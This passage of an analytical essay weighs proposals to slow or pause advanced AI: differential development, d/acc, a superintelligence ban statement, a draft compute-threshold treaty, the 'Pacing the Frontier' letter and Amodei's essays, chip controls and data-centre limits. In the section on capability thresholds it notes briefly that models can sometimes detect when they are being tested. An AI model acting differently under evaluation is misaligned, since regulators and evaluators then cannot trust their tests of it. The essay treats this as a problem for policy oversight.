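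Joy's own forecasts support Dertouzos. Joy thought scientists would quite likely make the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, within 20 years, but nobody has built one yet. A ban on nanotechnology would not have prevented any assemblers so far, but it might have stopped chipmakers from shrinking their circuits, depending on how officials defined "nanotechnology". This supports Kurzweil's complaint that the field was too broad to ban. Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground applies less well to advanced AI, at least while training a leading model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

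### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on extinction risks, two years after Joy's essay. He doubted that people could prevent a feasible and profitable technology for ever, but thought they could often affect which technology came first. He wanted defences against nanotechnology to exist before many countries could use it to attack.

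Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into advice for governments and funders in a 2022 paper. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous one safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. Solar power, for example, is a substitute for coal, and governments have subsidised it for years to bring it into use sooner than the market would have. The policy requires people to foresee roughly what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink's team thinks that both are sometimes possible, and that the policy can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

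The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 14, and each year without the defence carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over the four years without a defence is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. If a funder gets the defence finished three years sooner, the risk falls to 2 percent. If governments instead slow all technology to half speed, the two technologies arrive in years 20 and 28, and the risk rises to about 15 percent. In this example, broad opposition to technology would be harmful even if survival were all that mattered.

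However, the funder has to know which technology is the defence. If it picks correctly 60 percent of the time, and a wrong choice brings the danger forward by three years, the gap shrinks by only 0.6 years on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3), instead of the three years that perfect foresight would give.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc in 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes much of the proposal. Buterin thinks the benefits of technology are enormous and is uneasy about slowing it down. But he thinks some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit won't lead people to the right ones. He wants people to build things that make it easier to defend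 than to attack, without giving a small group extreme power.

Vitalik Buterin treats AI as a special case because it is "a new type of mind" that could overtake people. He distrusts plans for a single world organisation to build it. In nine polls, he asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everybody or let one group have it ten years early. A majority chose delay in all nine. Nielsen points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency developer are especially likely to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

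Nielsen likes the proposal but doubts that anyone can easily sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive. People don't think of vaccines as weapons, but a group can kill people by withholding one. He finds it easier to ask whose interests a technology serves, though that can be hard to answer too.

Nielsen also asks who would pay for safety, a public good that markets undersupply. The makers of covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin doesn't explain how to change the market so that defence is profitable, or how to avoid discovering the "recipes for ruin" that no defence could stop.

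Protective and dangerous technologies are even harder to tell apart in AI. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and a method for making models follow instructions also makes them easier to sell. Differential development is a good reason to fund vaccines and secure software, but a much weaker guide to which AI research to support. It also doesn't by itself stop a company from training a dangerous model.

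### Four current texts

The proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern AI directly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement, which is a few lines long, begins by welcoming the health and prosperity that other AI tools may bring. It doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

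A month later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement meant to fill this gap. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to keep it at a registered site. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, but people could keep using today's models.

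The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for much less. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter, which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

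People with very different aims could sign the letter because it was vague. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed while promising to fight a permanent pause. Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as widely as they do about AI, officials would close it immediately. He also wrote that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security problems to machines that replace humanity.

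In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly, because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He said this would not halt training or technical progress.

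| Text | What it restricts | What it leaves free | How long it lasts | Chips, research and other technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | All other AI | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No limits on chips or other technology |
| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ calculations | Today's models and small training runs | Until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | Tracks AI chips and bans some AI research, but leaves other fields alone |
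| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Everything | No period given | Asks for work on tools for slowing AI |
| Amodei, September 2026 | How fast leading companies improve AI | Training and progress at a slower pace | No fixed period, but an extra year or two would help greatly | Keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and hopes AI will speed up medicine |

Amodei's remarks on chips come from *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Such controls limit who gets chips but don't stop manufacturers from improving them. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he can hardly be an opponent of progress. He also runs Anthropic, which profits from AI, and critics can reasonably ask whether he draws the line where the danger begins or where the cost to the company becomes too high.

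Amodei went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law for the leading companies. Under the law, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

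In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of this but wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If Amodei's only objection is that China would carry on, he disagrees with people who want a ban about diplomacy. If he would oppose a pause even with every relevant country taking part, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

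Governments have already restricted individual models without restricting anything else. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Electronics firms kept making chips in the meantime. But these restrictions lasted weeks or months, and one that has to last for decades is much harder to keep narrow.

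### How a narrow limit can grow

Suppose a government forbids training runs above a fixed number of calculations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as the common estimate has it, a developer can reach any given capability after five years with 3⁵, or 243, times fewer calculations. If chips also do 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year, the cost falls further:

3⁵ × 1.4⁵ ≈ 243 × 5.4 ≈ 1,300

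A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $770,000, which many universities and criminal gangs could afford.

With better methods, a developer can build the forbidden kind of model without exceeding the limit. Cheaper chips let more people break the limit, and do so in smaller buildings.

The time a limit lasts depends on how far below the danger it starts. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ calculations today and the law allows 10²⁴, better methods have to close a gap of 100-fold:

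ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Making the limit ten times stricter gains only another 2.1 years.

A government could keep up by lowering the limit every year. If it divided the limit by three each year, after ten years the limit would be about 59,000 times lower, at 1.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations. A gaming card that does 10¹⁴ calculations per second could do that many in about two days, so inspectors who began by watching a few giant data centres would now have to worry about home computers.

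The draft agreement's exemption of small clusters from registration has the same problem. Sixteen H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed for a year, can do about 2 × 10²³ calculations. After five more years of improvement in methods, that many calculations would achieve as much as nearly 5 × 10²⁵ do today, which is more than twice GPT-4's estimated training compute. An unregistered cluster could then train a model that only a few companies could build in 2023.

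The obvious way to prevent this is to stop the methods from improving, so Scher's team includes a ban on research. But research into more efficient training also helps people build programs that forecast the weather or read medical scans. If some research continued despite the ban, the government could also try to slow chip progress, which would affect phones, games and hospital scanners. Someone who started by opposing superintelligence would end up opposing much of the progress in computing, though not vaccines or better wheat.

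This is the strongest route from selective restraint to something like broad opposition, because anyone who wants one step to work has a reason to take the next, even if they weren't hostile to technology at the start. But the figures probably exaggerate how quickly this would happen. AI companies discover better methods partly by running large experiments, and some of those methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A ban on large runs would therefore slow the efficiency gains that undermine the ban. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, closing the 100-fold gap would take about 11 years. AI companies also pay for most of the progress in AI chips, so a lasting limit on training might slow that progress even if nobody banned it.

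Some estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency are much higher than 3-fold. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the limit would fail in two years. Nobody knows which rate would apply under a ban, because no country has tried one.

### Keeping the limit narrow

The simplest reply is that the limit doesn't have to last forever. If methods triple in efficiency each year, they become nine times better in two years, so a limit set ten times below the danger would still be low enough. Amodei wants about this much extra time. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a short slowdown could achieve a lot without restricting gaming cards.

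The reply doesn't work for somebody who thinks making AI safe will take 30 years. It also doesn't fit the statement on superintelligence well, since the ban that statement proposes would end only when scientists and the public are satisfied, which might never happen.

Another reply is to restrict models by what they can do instead of by how much computing went into them. Amodei has moved in this direction. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed outside tests for models above a compute threshold (summarised by ypyl, 2026, in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*). By November, according to Diario TI, he preferred to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no figures for these capability thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

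A capability threshold doesn't weaken as methods improve, because a model that can design a virus exceeds it however little the training cost. But regulators can test only the models they know about, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Amodei's law would also exempt smaller companies. That is sensible while only a few firms can build the most capable models, but at the rates above, a small company could reach today's frontier within several years. Regulators would then have to extend the law to small companies or rely on defences.

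Defences might be enough if the leading companies kept moving ahead. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that developers with the most computing power usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else time to prepare before it becomes cheap. A strict cap removes some of this warning, because if nobody may train a large model, the first person to find the ability might be someone with a small cluster who intends to keep it secret.

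Controlling the supply of chips is the most practical way to make a limit last without policing every computer. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over these companies could register each new AI chip and limit how many are made, while letting factories keep making phone processors. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three US bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

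Several things limit what chip controls can achieve. Millions of AI chips already exist and will work for years. Gaming cards do much of the same arithmetic, so a strict rule has to limit how many of them a person may connect. The supply of chips is concentrated today partly because new factories cost so much, but China is spending heavily to build its own industry. Chip controls therefore suit a restraint of perhaps five or ten years much better than a permanent one. They also affect trade and privacy from the first day, which is the objection Joy expected.

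People who want only to slow AI for a few years can fairly easily avoid opposing technology in general. Whether people who want to prevent superintelligence until further notice can also avoid it depends on how much AI research and computing they are willing to restrict, and the honest ones admit in their proposals that this may be a lot.

### Data centres

Limits on data centres, such as the August 2026 pause in Texas, restrict buildings rather than AI models. Campaigners often want them for reasons unrelated to extinction. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked the US Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, water use and pollution.

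Those are ordinary reasons for controlling an industry, and people can hold them without any view about superintelligence. Supporters of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter don't necessarily share them. Mowshowitz complains that some critics treated the letter as an alliance with opponents of data centres, although it doesn't mention data centres.

A limit on data centres would affect much more than AI, because they also store hospital records, process card payments and stream films. Unless the rule makes exceptions, it would delay a bank that needs more computers as well as OpenAI. Neighbours might pay less for electricity, but a power company might also cancel a new plant or transmission line that other customers would have used.

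A limit in only one state would probably have little effect on advanced AI. Suppose it permanently removed a tenth of the computing power available to AI developers worldwide, and they built nothing elsewhere to replace it. With effective compute growing 15.6-fold a year, they would make up the difference in about two weeks. The delay would be even shorter in practice, because they would move many of the projects to another state or country. A worldwide limit could have a much larger effect, because a lasting shortage of computing power slows the growth of effective compute.

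Data-centre limits meant to reduce AI risk would work better if they targeted sites with large numbers of AI chips rather than the whole industry. Their supporters would also need to track where the computing moves. If a size limit led companies to spread their chips over hundreds of small buildings, an international agreement would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a gigawatt data centre far more easily than a rented warehouse.
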